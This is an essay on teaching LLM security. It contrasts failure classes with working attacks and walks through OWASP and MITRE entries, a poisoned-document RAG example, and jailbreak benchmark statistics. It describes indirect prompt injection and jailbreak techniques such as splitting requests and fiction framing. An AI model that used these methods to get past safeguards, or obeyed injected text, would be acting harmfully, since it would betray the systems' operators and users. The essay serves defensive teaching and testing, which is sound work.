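# What LLM security education should teach: general methods or specific attacks

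## LLM attacks and the dispute over how to teach them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chatbots run on LLMs, as do a growing number of programs that read email, search documents, write code or make purchases for someone. Developers call a program that takes actions, such as making purchases, an agent. LLM security covers how people make these systems misbehave and how to prevent it. Universities, training companies and government agencies now teach it, mainly to software developers and security professionals, but they differ on how much of a working attack a student needs to see.

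### One stream of text

An assistant that summarises a customer's email receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the messages fetched by the program. All of this reaches the model as a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this stream, which also contains the model's own earlier reasoning, as all the input the model has. Model developers divide the stream with role tags, which mark passages as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool's output, such as a web page. The tags also indicate authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should take a tool's output into account without obeying it.

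Models learn to follow that ranking in training, but imperfectly. Ye and colleagues found that models also infer the source of a passage from other features of the text, which can outweigh the tag. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types something into a web form and the database behind the site runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database doesn't run the text. LLMs have no equivalent separation because, as he puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop these attacks completely, and he advises developers to plan for the ones that succeed.

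A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model, or the system around it, from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Some safeguards are built into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. This training hides a capability without removing it. Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, starts from the fact that models gain usable hazardous knowledge in their first round of training and learn to refuse afterwards. Other safeguards are placed around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, limits on the tools it can use, and a requirement that a person approve each payment.

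David C emphasizes this kind of outer limit most. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from some party, its permissions should drop to that party's. An assistant reading mail from strangers could then do only what the developer would let a stranger do, even if a message manipulated the model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

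A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce output that its safeguards should block. Usually the attacker is the user, and the safeguard is the model's training to refuse such requests.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model does, although the recruiter typed nothing unusual and the candidate never had access to the system. Security writers call this indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker types into the application and tries to override the developer's instructions. The damage an injection can do depends on what the system can do. If the system can send mail or move money, David C says the developer should assume that a successful attacker can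 do so too.

People who work in the field use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely. Willison (2024), who gave prompt injection its name, complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself, whereas prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, instead classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when the attacker's text imitates a higher-ranking role.

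Willison's version has a practical advantage for teaching. A developer who builds on someone else's model has little control over how it learned to refuse, but decides which documents it reads and what it can do afterwards. Students taught to treat the two as one problem could easily conclude, wrongly, that a model with a good record of refusing harmful requests is safe to connect to a mailbox.

### Red teaming and coordinated disclosure

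Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the bank Capital One, breaks the work into parts. A person or another model produces attacks, an evaluator judges whether each reply counts as a failure, and the team adds up the results and strengthens the safeguards. In automated set-ups, the attacking model receives the evaluator's verdict, adjusts its attempt and tries again. Human testers are inventive but expensive, and safety teams that used crowdworkers found that many of the attacks followed a template and added little coverage. Red teaming differs from crime in permission and purpose, but the methods can be identical, so a course that teaches it has a misuse problem.

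Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. It suits software that has an owner and a patch, but it suits LLMs less well. A company can block a particular attack on its own model, but if David C is right about the cause, it cannot remove the weakness, and its competitors' models have the same one. Rando also takes it as known that patches against individual jailbreaks do not fix the underlying vulnerability. Researchers can use disclosure rules to decide when to publish a specific attack, but the rules are much less help to a teacher deciding whether to include it in a lesson.

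### The OWASP list

Much of the teaching in this field relies on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes it as a community-maintained list of the ten most critical risks in software built on LLMs, with attack scenarios and mitigations for each. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026 for developers, architects, security teams and the executives responsible for them. The list below follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and adds a plain-language explanation of each risk.

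| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The model follows instructions from someone with no right to give them |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or plug-in from outside brings a weakness with it |
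| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with what a model learns from, or with the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up costs or slow the service to a halt |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model produces false statements and people rely on them |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Background text that users should not see reaches them |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The numerical index a system uses to look up documents leaks data or returns corrupted material |
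| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

Most of these are failure classes, which name a kind of weakness by its cause without specifying the many attacks that could exploit it. A couple, such as misinformation, look more like outcomes than causes. The ranking rests partly on professional judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although the number of recorded incidents is relatively low.

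### Failure classes or working attacks

A lesson on prompt injection, for example, can explain this class of failure and teach students how to test for it in systems they haven't seen before, or it can start from attacks that work and have students carry them out.

Defensive benefit, misuse and shelf life all bear on the choice. Defensive benefit is how much better students protect real systems after the lesson, and whether practising attacks adds to it is an empirical question with its own literature. Misuse is a concern because anyone can learn to run an attack from a page written for defenders. Shelf life matters because companies replace their models and add filters, so an exact attack may stop working before the course has been taught twice, while the class of attacks it belongs to persists. These considerations do not always favour the same lesson. An attack that no longer works is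 fairly safe to print and may still illustrate its class very well, but practising it does not teach students to break any current system.

Some teachers would teach only classes of vulnerability. Their best argument is that an attacker can reword an injection without limit, so knowing one wording protects against almost nothing. David C warns developers against filters that look for known bad phrases for this reason. The knowledge that changes a design is more general, namely that the model can be confused, so what it can do should be restricted. He considers awareness of prompt injection as a class of vulnerability to be a first step, and observes that many courses for developers cover it, though not all. Rando makes a related case to researchers, urging them to look for new kinds of vulnerability and stop publishing small variations on old jailbreaks. He also records an objection from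 colleagues, that incremental work brings people into the field and builds shared knowledge. He largely agrees, but would still prefer that the effort go to more promising problems. The objection is, if anything, stronger in a classroom, where nobody expects a student's exercise to be new.

Loyola Marymount University publishes course notes that come close to this approach. They go through an OWASP list, explain why the input checks that protect ordinary websites fail against natural language, and set out twelve principles for building safer applications, such as treating every input as untrusted and giving an agent only the permissions it needs. Even broad categories go out of date, though slowly. The notes use an older edition of the list, with headings for model theft and insecure plug-in design that the 2026 edition does not have.

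Besides classes of attack, the notes include a few sample phrases and an exercise that asks students to try prompt injection on a public LLM service without causing harm. The exercise is poor as written because it doesn't mention getting the service's permission, which would make it red teaming. Another exercise is much better because students attack something they own and learn something that remains useful beyond any particular attack. They write a simple filter against injections, try to get past it, count how many attacks get through and how many harmless inputs it blocks, and then consider what this implies about relying on filters.

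Other teachers build the course on exploitation. They hold that security is a practical skill, and that people who have only read about an attack will neither recognise it in a running system nor understand how an intruder gets from one small weakness to the next. OffSec's commercial course *Advanced AI Red Teaming (AI-300)* (2026) is a clear example. The first of its eleven modules is an introduction, and the second covers finding AI components in a target network. The next seven cover attacks on agents, groups of agents that trust one another, document retrieval, embeddings (the numerical form in which such systems store text), the connections between models and tools, the supply chain and the underlying servers. The tenth covers threat modelling, which means identifying what is valuable in a system and how an attacker might reach it, and the last is a simulated attack on a company. To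 earn the certificate, students must break into a realistic corporate environment in a 24-hour practical exam.

OffSec's *Introducing OSAI* (2026), the press release for that certificate, calls it "the definitive antidote to superficial understanding". This is advertising, not evidence that the method works, but it does state the company's view. OffSec's shorter offering, *LLM Red Teaming*, takes 30 hours. Its objectives include demonstrating prompt injection and jailbreaking, and testing in an ethical and structured way.

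Universities as well as companies offer hands-on teaching. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a university course that introduces the OWASP classes through practice attacks on exercise applications. Students try an injection against a review site, get past safety measures, extract hidden prompts and, at the end, use a poisoned document to make an agent run a command it should not. The stated reasons for teaching this early are that models typically have no built-in security, so the developers who build on them must provide it, and that new kinds of attack keep appearing. Students learn the failure classes and the attacks together, and the classes determine which attacks they practise.

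A third group would teach both but control who receives the operational detail. Explanations of attack classes, and methods for testing and defence, would be open to everyone. Exact attacks would go only to people whose role the teacher has checked or who work inside a closed lab. This would give professional testers the material they need while keeping it from casual readers. It could also exclude students and independent researchers who have good reasons to want access, and it depends on the restrictions being effective.

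Current teaching only partly follows this arrangement. OffSec comes closest with AI-300, a course for experienced security professionals that starts at $1,749. An OffSec employee supervises each exam inside a private network. But a fee shuts out people without money, who are not the same people as those with bad intentions, and exam supervision protects the value of the certificate. The course page doesn't mention any check on who learners are or why they want to learn.

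## From failure class to ready-made attack

Few courses teach only failure classes or only specific attacks, so teachers need finer distinctions. The most useful one is how much a reader would still have to work out before carrying out an attack. By this measure, there are roughly five levels of detail.

| Level | What the text contains | What a reader can do afterwards | What the reader still has to work out |
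|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general reason why LLM systems fail, or a design rule that follows from it | Ask sensible questions about any system, including one that nobody has attacked yet | Where a given system is weak |
| Failure class | A kind of weakness, with its cause and the conditions in which it occurs | Recognise the weakness in a design and decide what to test or restrict | How someone would exploit it |
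| Technique | A way of exploiting the class, tied to no product and not ready to run | Plan a test, or an attack | The wording, the target and the adjustments in between |
| Recipe | An exact prompt, template or procedure | Carry out the attack without understanding it | Almost nothing, as long as the recipe still works |
| Tool | Software that produces, sends and scores attacks | Run many attacks on many systems and repeat them when a model changes | Where to point it |

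Each passage has its own level, so a single page can contain several. The level is separate from severity. An exact prompt that makes a chatbot talk like a pirate is a recipe even though it does little harm, and a principle may concern systems that move money.

### One poisoned document at every level

Imagine a company whose assistant answers staff questions from a shared folder. Before the model replies, a program searches an index of the folder for passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppliers can upload files to the folder, and the assistant can send email.

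A lesson at the level of principle explains that any retrieved passage might steer the model, because the model receives all its input in one stream. A reader who knows only this can already ask who can write to the folder and what the assistant can do after reading a stranger's file. Those questions may be enough to improve the design, for instance by blocking outgoing email whenever the assistant has read a supplier's document.

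The failure class is indirect prompt injection. MITRE, a US non-profit, has entries on it in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The broader entry, *LLM Prompt Injection*, covers crafted inputs that make a model act in unintended ways, which is too general to show a developer where to look. *Indirect* adds the channel, a separate source such as a database or a website. A developer can then mark every source that outsiders can write to on a diagram of the system. The developer can also see that a filter on what staff type into the chat won't catch anything in a supplier's file.

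A technique explains how someone would use such a channel. In MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, the attacker puts a manipulated document where the system will index it, and may write it so that it comes up for a particular question. The document might contain false information, instructions to the model or fake index entries. The reader learns that the search has to pick the document and the model then has to act on it. A tester can check each step separately on a copy of the system, using a harmless instruction. An attacker learns the same two steps, but neither of them has a working document yet.

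A recipe would give the full text of that document, the question it should match, where to put the file, and the model and settings it worked on. Someone could copy the file into a similar folder without knowing what an index is.

A tool would write many versions of the document, load them into the index, ask the questions, check the replies and keep the versions that succeed. The company's own testers would have good reason to want one, since repeating tests by hand is tedious. In *CWE-1427*, an entry on prompt injection in another of its catalogues, MITRE advises running each test case several times, because an LLM's answers vary, and testing again whenever the model changes.

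The same entry recommends finding the weakness in a running system by adapting known injection techniques to that system. A developer who had learned only the failure class could not follow that advice, so defenders also have some use for the more operational levels.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and exploits

Software security already catalogues weaknesses, vulnerabilities and attack methods separately. In MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a weakness is an underlying condition that can lead to problems in many products, and a vulnerability is a specific instance of it in one product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists weaknesses, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list covers vulnerabilities, and CAPEC covers common methods of attack. Exploit code and packaged attack tools circulate separately from all three.

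Four of the five levels have counterparts in software security. A CWE entry describes a failure class, a CAPEC entry describes a technique, exploit code is a recipe, and an exploit toolkit is a tool. The fifth level, principles, has only a loose counterpart in the most abstract CWE entries.

One weakness can underlie many vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 19 vulnerabilities to CWE-1427. The newest, from August 2026, is in Amazon software for building agents, where an injection could bypass the consent step for running commands.

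A CVE record doesn't fit any of the five levels. In June 2025 Microsoft published one for a flaw in its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in one sentence, which says that an unauthorised attacker could use command injection to disclose information over a network. The severity score is 9.3 out of 10. A reader learns which product failed, roughly how and how badly, but almost nothing that would help to repeat the attack. Since a text can specify where a flaw is without explaining how to exploit it, removing product names doesn't necessarily make a lesson safer.

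The Copilot flaw also shows that people who record LLM flaws have not agreed on how to classify them. INCIBE's copy lists it as command injection, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it under the broader class of injection. Neither uses CWE-1427, although MITRE had added that class in November 2024. MITRE warns that a different class might be needed when a prompt draws on third-party sources that the developer should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. By that reasoning, the poisoned document may not belong under CWE-1427.

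Software security also has a measure of how much work an attacker has left. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which organisations use to rate flaws, grades the state of the available exploits. *Exploit Maturity*, from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, sets out successive versions of this grade. An earlier version had four main steps: no exploit code, code that might need substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker, code that worked in most situations, and code that worked in every situation or spread by itself. The current version has fewer steps, but it puts a flaw for which a simple attack toolkit exists in the same grade as one that attackers have already targeted. This supports treating attack tools as a level of their own.

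MITRE's catalogues also have grades within each level. In the *CWE Glossary*, the most abstract weaknesses are "pillars", such as incorrect calculation, while a "base" weakness has enough detail to suggest ways of detecting and preventing it. CWE-1427 is a base weakness. The *CAPEC Glossary* defines three grades of attack pattern. A "meta" pattern describes a general approach and suits discussions of design, and a "standard" pattern explains a specific technique. A "detailed" pattern usually targets a particular technology and gives the complete sequence of steps, so it seems little different from a recipe without the exact input.

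### Where the parallel breaks

MITRE defines an exploit as "an input or action" designed to take advantage of a weakness and cause some technical harm. For ordinary software, this is often code, or data built to fit one program exactly. Someone who reads a clear account of the flaw still has to build that input and get it to run, which many people can't do. But an injection can be a few ordinary sentences, and MITRE's CWE entry notes that attackers can insert their instructions "in plain human language". The description and the attack are then both prose, so a writer who explains a technique well and includes an example of what the attacker would write may have given readers most of what they need to carry it out.

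The top grade on the older scoring scale included flaws that a person can trigger by hand, without exploit code, provided that details of the method are widely available. Publishing a technique could therefore move a flaw from the bottom grade to the top without anyone writing a program.

A model can reduce the remaining work further by doing the writing, as in automated red teaming. The attacker then needs less skill with words, but still needs some idea of what to ask for. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) list this use of models as a separate category of attack in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies with literature up to May 2026.

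Some attacks on LLMs are harder to reproduce from a description. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, from the ATLAS catalogue, also covers strings of tokens that an algorithm has optimised and that look like nonsense to a human reader. Someone who knows how the method works still needs software to produce such a string, and some methods also require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. As with ordinary exploits, a writer can describe these attacks without supplying a working one. The poisoned document is an intermediate case. Writing the instruction is easy, but the attacker also has to get the file into the folder and make the search choose it, and both depend on the particular system. Explaining an ordinary-language jailbreak therefore probably helps an attacker more, sentence for sentence, than explaining either of the other two attacks.

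### Idea hazards and data hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Information Hazards* (2011), before LLMs existed. He defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs because "the details can be figured out".

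Bostrom's categories describe the form information takes at each of the five levels well. Principles and failure classes are ideas, recipes and tools are data, and techniques are mostly ideas with some data mixed in. But the categories are a poor guide to risk, because how dangerous an idea is depends on what its reader can already do. Acting on the idea of a fission bomb takes physicists, industrial plant and rare material, while acting on the idea behind some jailbreaks takes only the ability to write a paragraph and open an account. When an idea needs so little preparation, it can be nearly as dangerous as the data. Data can also carry very little hazard, as when an exact prompt no longer works on anything. Bostrom didn't intend his categories to settle how dangerous information is, and he says that he isn't trying to determine how common or serious the harms are.

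He also notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try it. Blacking out the prompt on a slide of a successful attack removes the data but still shows that the attack worked. He warns too that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because people infer that whatever is hidden must be valuable, so the blacked-out prompt might attract more interest than a lesson that never needed it.

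Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which falls outside the five levels. An adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find effective ones. Pointing out an especially potent one shortens that search, even if it was already public.

### Hard cases

People could easily disagree about where the MITRE jailbreak entry belongs. Its opening definition would suit a failure class, except that it names a result (the model ignoring its safeguards) rather than a cause. The entry then lists nine strategies, including presenting the request as fiction and working up to it over several turns. Most get about a sentence, and several come with a short sample phrase.

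Deleting the phrases would reduce the risk only slightly, because most of the descriptions already indicate what to write. The phrases are also not finished attacks, since MITRE says that attackers revise their prompts until one succeeds, while providers keep updating their defences. They also show defenders roughly what an attempt looks like in a log. The list is best treated as a set of techniques with parts of specific attacks attached. Its references deserve more caution. MITRE notes that people publish working jailbreak prompts and share models altered so that they no longer refuse, and it cites sources for both. A course that copies the entry with its links could give students access to these prompts and models.

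MITRE's CWE entry on prompt injection describes a failure class, but it also contains a complete sample attack. The target is an imaginary program that explains the difference between two CWE numbers, and the attacker adds a request for a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. This is technically a ready-made attack, but the program doesn't exist, the aim is silly, and the example is there to explain a fix. MITRE follows it with a check that accepts only a properly formed CWE number. The sample makes it easier for a student to see why that check stops this attack and any rewording of it.

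A teacher can't tell from a definition's precision alone how close it is to a ready-made attack. Hong and colleagues sort attacks, defences and model vulnerabilities into three linked taxonomies. The attack labels record what access the attacker has and how the attack works, while the vulnerability labels record the condition in the model that makes it fail. This is close to the distinction between technique and failure class. Each subcategory is defined in a sentence or so, which has to be exact for the labels to mean much, and some definitions are exact enough to try. One subcategory covers splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts for the model to put back together, and someone with no training could start from that. Another covers searching for a prompt using a model's gradients, the internal signals that show how a change in the input would alter the output. That definition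 is about as long and precise, but it is nearly useless to a reader without programming skill and access to the model's internals.

The same publication also covers the other levels. Along with the taxonomies, the researchers released 445,752 jailbreak prompts (recipes), each paired with a system prompt, and a platform for running attacks and defences against models (a tool). A course can teach from the taxonomies without sending students to either release.

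A ranking of attack classes is an obvious attention hazard even if it describes no methods, though on the five levels it would count as class-level material and look harmless. How much it would help an attacker depends on how reliable it is, and there is reason to doubt its reliability. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests. Excluding a single method could reverse one category's advantage over another. Success also varied with the assistant model that helped produce the attacks. Some attacks scored badly because the tested model failed to carry out the altered request, not because it was safer. The researchers therefore argue against rankings that omit the test conditions.

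Such a ranking could lead both attackers and defenders to choose badly. Specifying the model, settings and defences would make it more accurate, and therefore both more useful and a greater attention hazard. The hazard also depends on how broad the categories are. An attacker learns very little from seeing prompt injection first on the OWASP list, and MITRE publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses as an aid to education. A ranking of narrow techniques against a model now in use would be much more sensitive, even if it included no prompts.

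### A matter of degree

Failure classes and ready-made attacks differ by degree, with techniques in between. CAPEC uses three grades to describe that range, and a sentence that gives one reader a topic to study can give another an attack to try. Even abstract descriptions carry some risk. MITRE concedes in its FAQ that any public discussion of weaknesses may help an attacker. It argues that the benefits to developers are greater, but offers no measurements.

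The recipe end is easier to identify, because text that someone can copy and use unchanged is a recipe whoever reads it. A rule such as "categories, not recipes" is therefore easy to apply to finished prompts but much harder to apply to a well-explained technique. For techniques, a teacher can ask what a newcomer would still need to try the attack. If they would need only a little wording, the passage is close to a recipe even if it contains no prompt. It is still some way from one if they would also need programming skill, the model's weights or access to a particular company's folder.

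## What methodological understanding consists of

Someone who understands the methods of LLM security can work out how an attacker might use an unfamiliar system to do harm, test that idea fairly and use the result to improve the system's design. The steps are much the same for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The company whose assistant reads suppliers' files from a shared folder and can send email again serves as an example.

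### Starting from the harm

The work begins with a threat model, which should cover who the attacker is, what they want, how they could reach it, and what limits them. At the company, the target might be the customer contracts in the folder. The attacker could be a supplier who can upload files but can't see the assistant's settings or its replies to staff. The supplier's limits include time, money, and the number of files they could upload before someone noticed.

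*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-part scheme that Microsoft's red team uses for this.

| Part | Meaning | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole application under test | The assistant, the search index, the folder and the email account |
| Actor | The person whose behaviour the testers imitate | A supplier who can upload files |
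| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of an attack, its methods, and the steps for repeating it | Uploading a file that contains instructions |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model follows instructions in retrieved text |
| Impact | The harm that results | Contracts leave the company by email |

The team recommends planning from the bottom of this list up. Testers choose a harm that matters and then look for ways to cause it, which makes their findings more likely to concern a real risk. A tester who starts from a favourite attack might spend a week making the assistant swear, which would embarrass the company but not lose it any contracts.

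The system's capabilities also narrow the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to read text in certain encodings, so encoded attacks on it are probably a waste of effort. The setting matters too, since a model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write fiction. The actor may also cause harm by accident. For example, an honest supplier might write "please forward this to your accounts department" in a covering note, and the assistant might treat that as a command.

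Microsoft's scheme has no separate entry for the attacker's budget. But Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical aim of security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, and testers can't judge that without estimating what the attacker can afford.

Testers should next state a hypothesis about a class of failures. "The assistant follows instructions in files that suppliers can write" is specific enough to be proved wrong, and testers can work out from it what to vary, such as the wording, the type of file and the question that staff ask. "The assistant falls for this prompt" would limit the test to one wording.

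Testers also need to decide in advance what counts as a success. *Designing a Red-Team Plan*, a lesson from an online self-study course, makes students write this down for each category of attack before they try anything, because numbers aren't comparable when testers apply different standards. At the company, a success could be a test email arriving in an inbox that the testers own.

### The same request with and without the attack

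The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It can mislead because systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. Suppose testers upload a file containing an instruction meant to make the assistant give staff a wrong delivery date, and the assistant gives a wrong date in 10% of trials. If it also gets the date wrong in 4% of trials with the instruction removed, the attack accounts for only about six of the ten percentage points. Testers therefore run matched trials that differ only in whether the attack is present.

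*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, released the benchmark in October 2026. The researchers sent 264 prompts asking for harmful material, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, to eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They sent each prompt both in its plain form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The simulated attacker could send only one message and see only the reply.

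Across the eleven attacks the researchers report, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The gap varied widely between systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

The effect of the attacks also varied by kind of harm. For violent crime, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% for plain requests to 16.67% under attack, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues reason that attacks can raise the rate most where systems nearly always refuse the plain request, and less where the rate is already high. The 1.56% figure represents only three unsafe responses out of 192, from 24 prompts sent to eight systems.

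The two headline percentages don't estimate how often people receive unsafe replies in daily use, because the researchers selected both the prompts and the attacks. They kept only prompts that at least two of twelve systems had answered unsafely in a trial, then favoured those that most systems had handled safely. They also chose the attack settings that succeeded most often on a separate set of prompts. The gap between the percentages is more informative than either one because both were measured with the same harmful requests and settings. It can't be compared with the 19.8-point gap from an earlier version of the benchmark, which used different systems, prompts, attacks and judges.

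Even a careful team can fail to keep a comparison matched. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude any model that had helped prepare the attacks, but found after the test that one of the eight systems had done so. They kept its result and warn that its gap may be too large.

The researchers chose attacks using a taxonomy that classifies jailbreaks by how they work, separately from the harm requested. It has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and each attack belongs to exactly one mechanism. MLCommons (2026) introduced it in February to replace ad hoc testing with something outsiders could check. Students can use it to find gaps in coverage. The researchers built at least one attack for every category, but they had to drop the results for one attack because their judge couldn't handle it, which left a whole category without results. Average unsafe rates also ranged from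 about 12% to 35.7% across categories, so an overall average depends heavily on which attacks are included.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The email test needs no interpretation, since the message either arrives or doesn't. Testers should look for outcomes like that where they can. With a jailbreak, a person or a model usually has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges good enough for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where they sometimes needed experts.

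Researchers also disagree about what the judge should look for. Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published success rates, partly because one study counts any reply that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, another requires a real attempt to answer, and a third requires the reply to deliver what the attacker wanted. An attack could score well on the loosest definition by producing vague, useless replies.

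Their own judge is a group of models that scores each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives information that would help someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a reply that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe, so the judge can catch a reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it.

The researchers compared candidate judges with human labels on 859 replies. The judge they selected passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss few unsafe replies, accepting more false alarms as a result.

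These error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. If the true unsafe share is t, the judge should label a share of 0.836t + 0.379(1 − t) unsafe. Even if every reply were safe, that would be 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% in the results. Solving for t gives −42%, which is impossible. The error rates from the labelled replies evidently don't apply to the full test, perhaps because the labelled replies were harder to judge than most. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise, although they consider the judge stable enough for ranking systems against one another.

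A judging error that differs between the two conditions can distort the comparison more than a larger error that is the same in both. Suppose a system never gives an unsafe reply, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its replies to plain requests and 12% of its replies to attacks, which tend to be stranger and harder to read. Attacks will then appear to raise the rate of unsafe replies by seven percentage points. Judges therefore need checking on replies to plain requests and on replies to each kind of attack.

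Human labels need checking too. Nine people independently labelled 40 of the replies. Their agreement was high on whether a reply was safe or unsafe (0.88, where 1 is perfect), but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two underlying scales. One person labelled the rest, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. MLCommons had already warned that the judge in the first version of the benchmark was "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", and the later judge still misses its accuracy target.

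This account is at least unusually open. *Position* (2025), a paper on the weaknesses of LLM safety evaluations, lists the lack of any manual check and the variety of judges among the field's common faults.

### When an attack seems to make a system safer

The three systems with fewer unsafe responses under attack were Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't yet choose between them. A system may have failed to understand the rewritten request and replied with something harmless. It may have given a harmful reply in a form the judge couldn't read. Or it may have recognised the jailbreak and refused. A small difference could also be due to chance, since each system's plain rate comes from only 264 replies.

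These explanations have different consequences. A system that can't follow a rewritten request may become vulnerable when its developer releases a more capable version. One that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also refuse harmless requests in unusual formats, such as a student's role-play exercise. If the judge is wrong, the system may be no safer.

A tester could separate some of these possibilities by rewriting harmless requests in the same way. If the system answers them sensibly, it can read the format, so an inability to read it doesn't explain the original result. If it refuses them, it is probably reacting to the format. If it replies with nonsense, it probably didn't understand. A person would then read a sample of the replies to the harmful requests to see what the judge had missed. Maple and colleagues say they may later test whether a refusal comes from the form of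 the jailbreak or from the harm requested. A student can't learn this reasoning from a list of working prompts, because knowing that an attack "failed" doesn't reveal why.

### Six successes in 200 attempts

If the company's testers make 200 attempts and the email arrives six times, the attack success rate is 3%, which is realistic for a contest-style test. In a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, success rates against individual models available in early 2025 ranged from about 1.5% to 6.5%.

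Another 200 attempts would probably produce a slightly different number, so the testers should report a range. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval, from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. With a measured rate p, n attempts and z = 1.96, its centre is

(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

and it extends on each side by

z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.03 and n = 200, the centre is 3.9% and the interval extends 2.5 percentage points on each side, from about 1.4% to 6.4%. A simpler textbook formula would give 0.6% to 5.4%, but if all 200 attempts fail, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the system is proven safe. The Wilson method gives an upper limit of about 1.9% in that case.

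Attackers rarely stop after one try. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. The two ends of the interval give roughly 50% and 96%. Even a true rate of 1.9%, which 200 straight failures can't rule out, would give the attacker a 61% chance over 50 attempts. Limiting the attacker to five attempts at 3% would reduce the chance to 14%, so the threat model needs to state how many attempts the attacker gets. *Position* counts the confusion of single-attempt and many-attempt attacks as a fault.

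But the attempts probably aren't independent. Suppose the 200 attempts were ten trials each of 20 wordings, and all six successes came from one wording. That wording works about 60% of the time, and the other 19 may never work. An attacker who picks one of the 20 at random and repeats it 50 times has only about a 5% chance of success. An attacker who cycles through the whole list tries the successful wording two or three times in 50 attempts and has at least an 84% chance, even though the average success rate per attempt is 3% in both cases.

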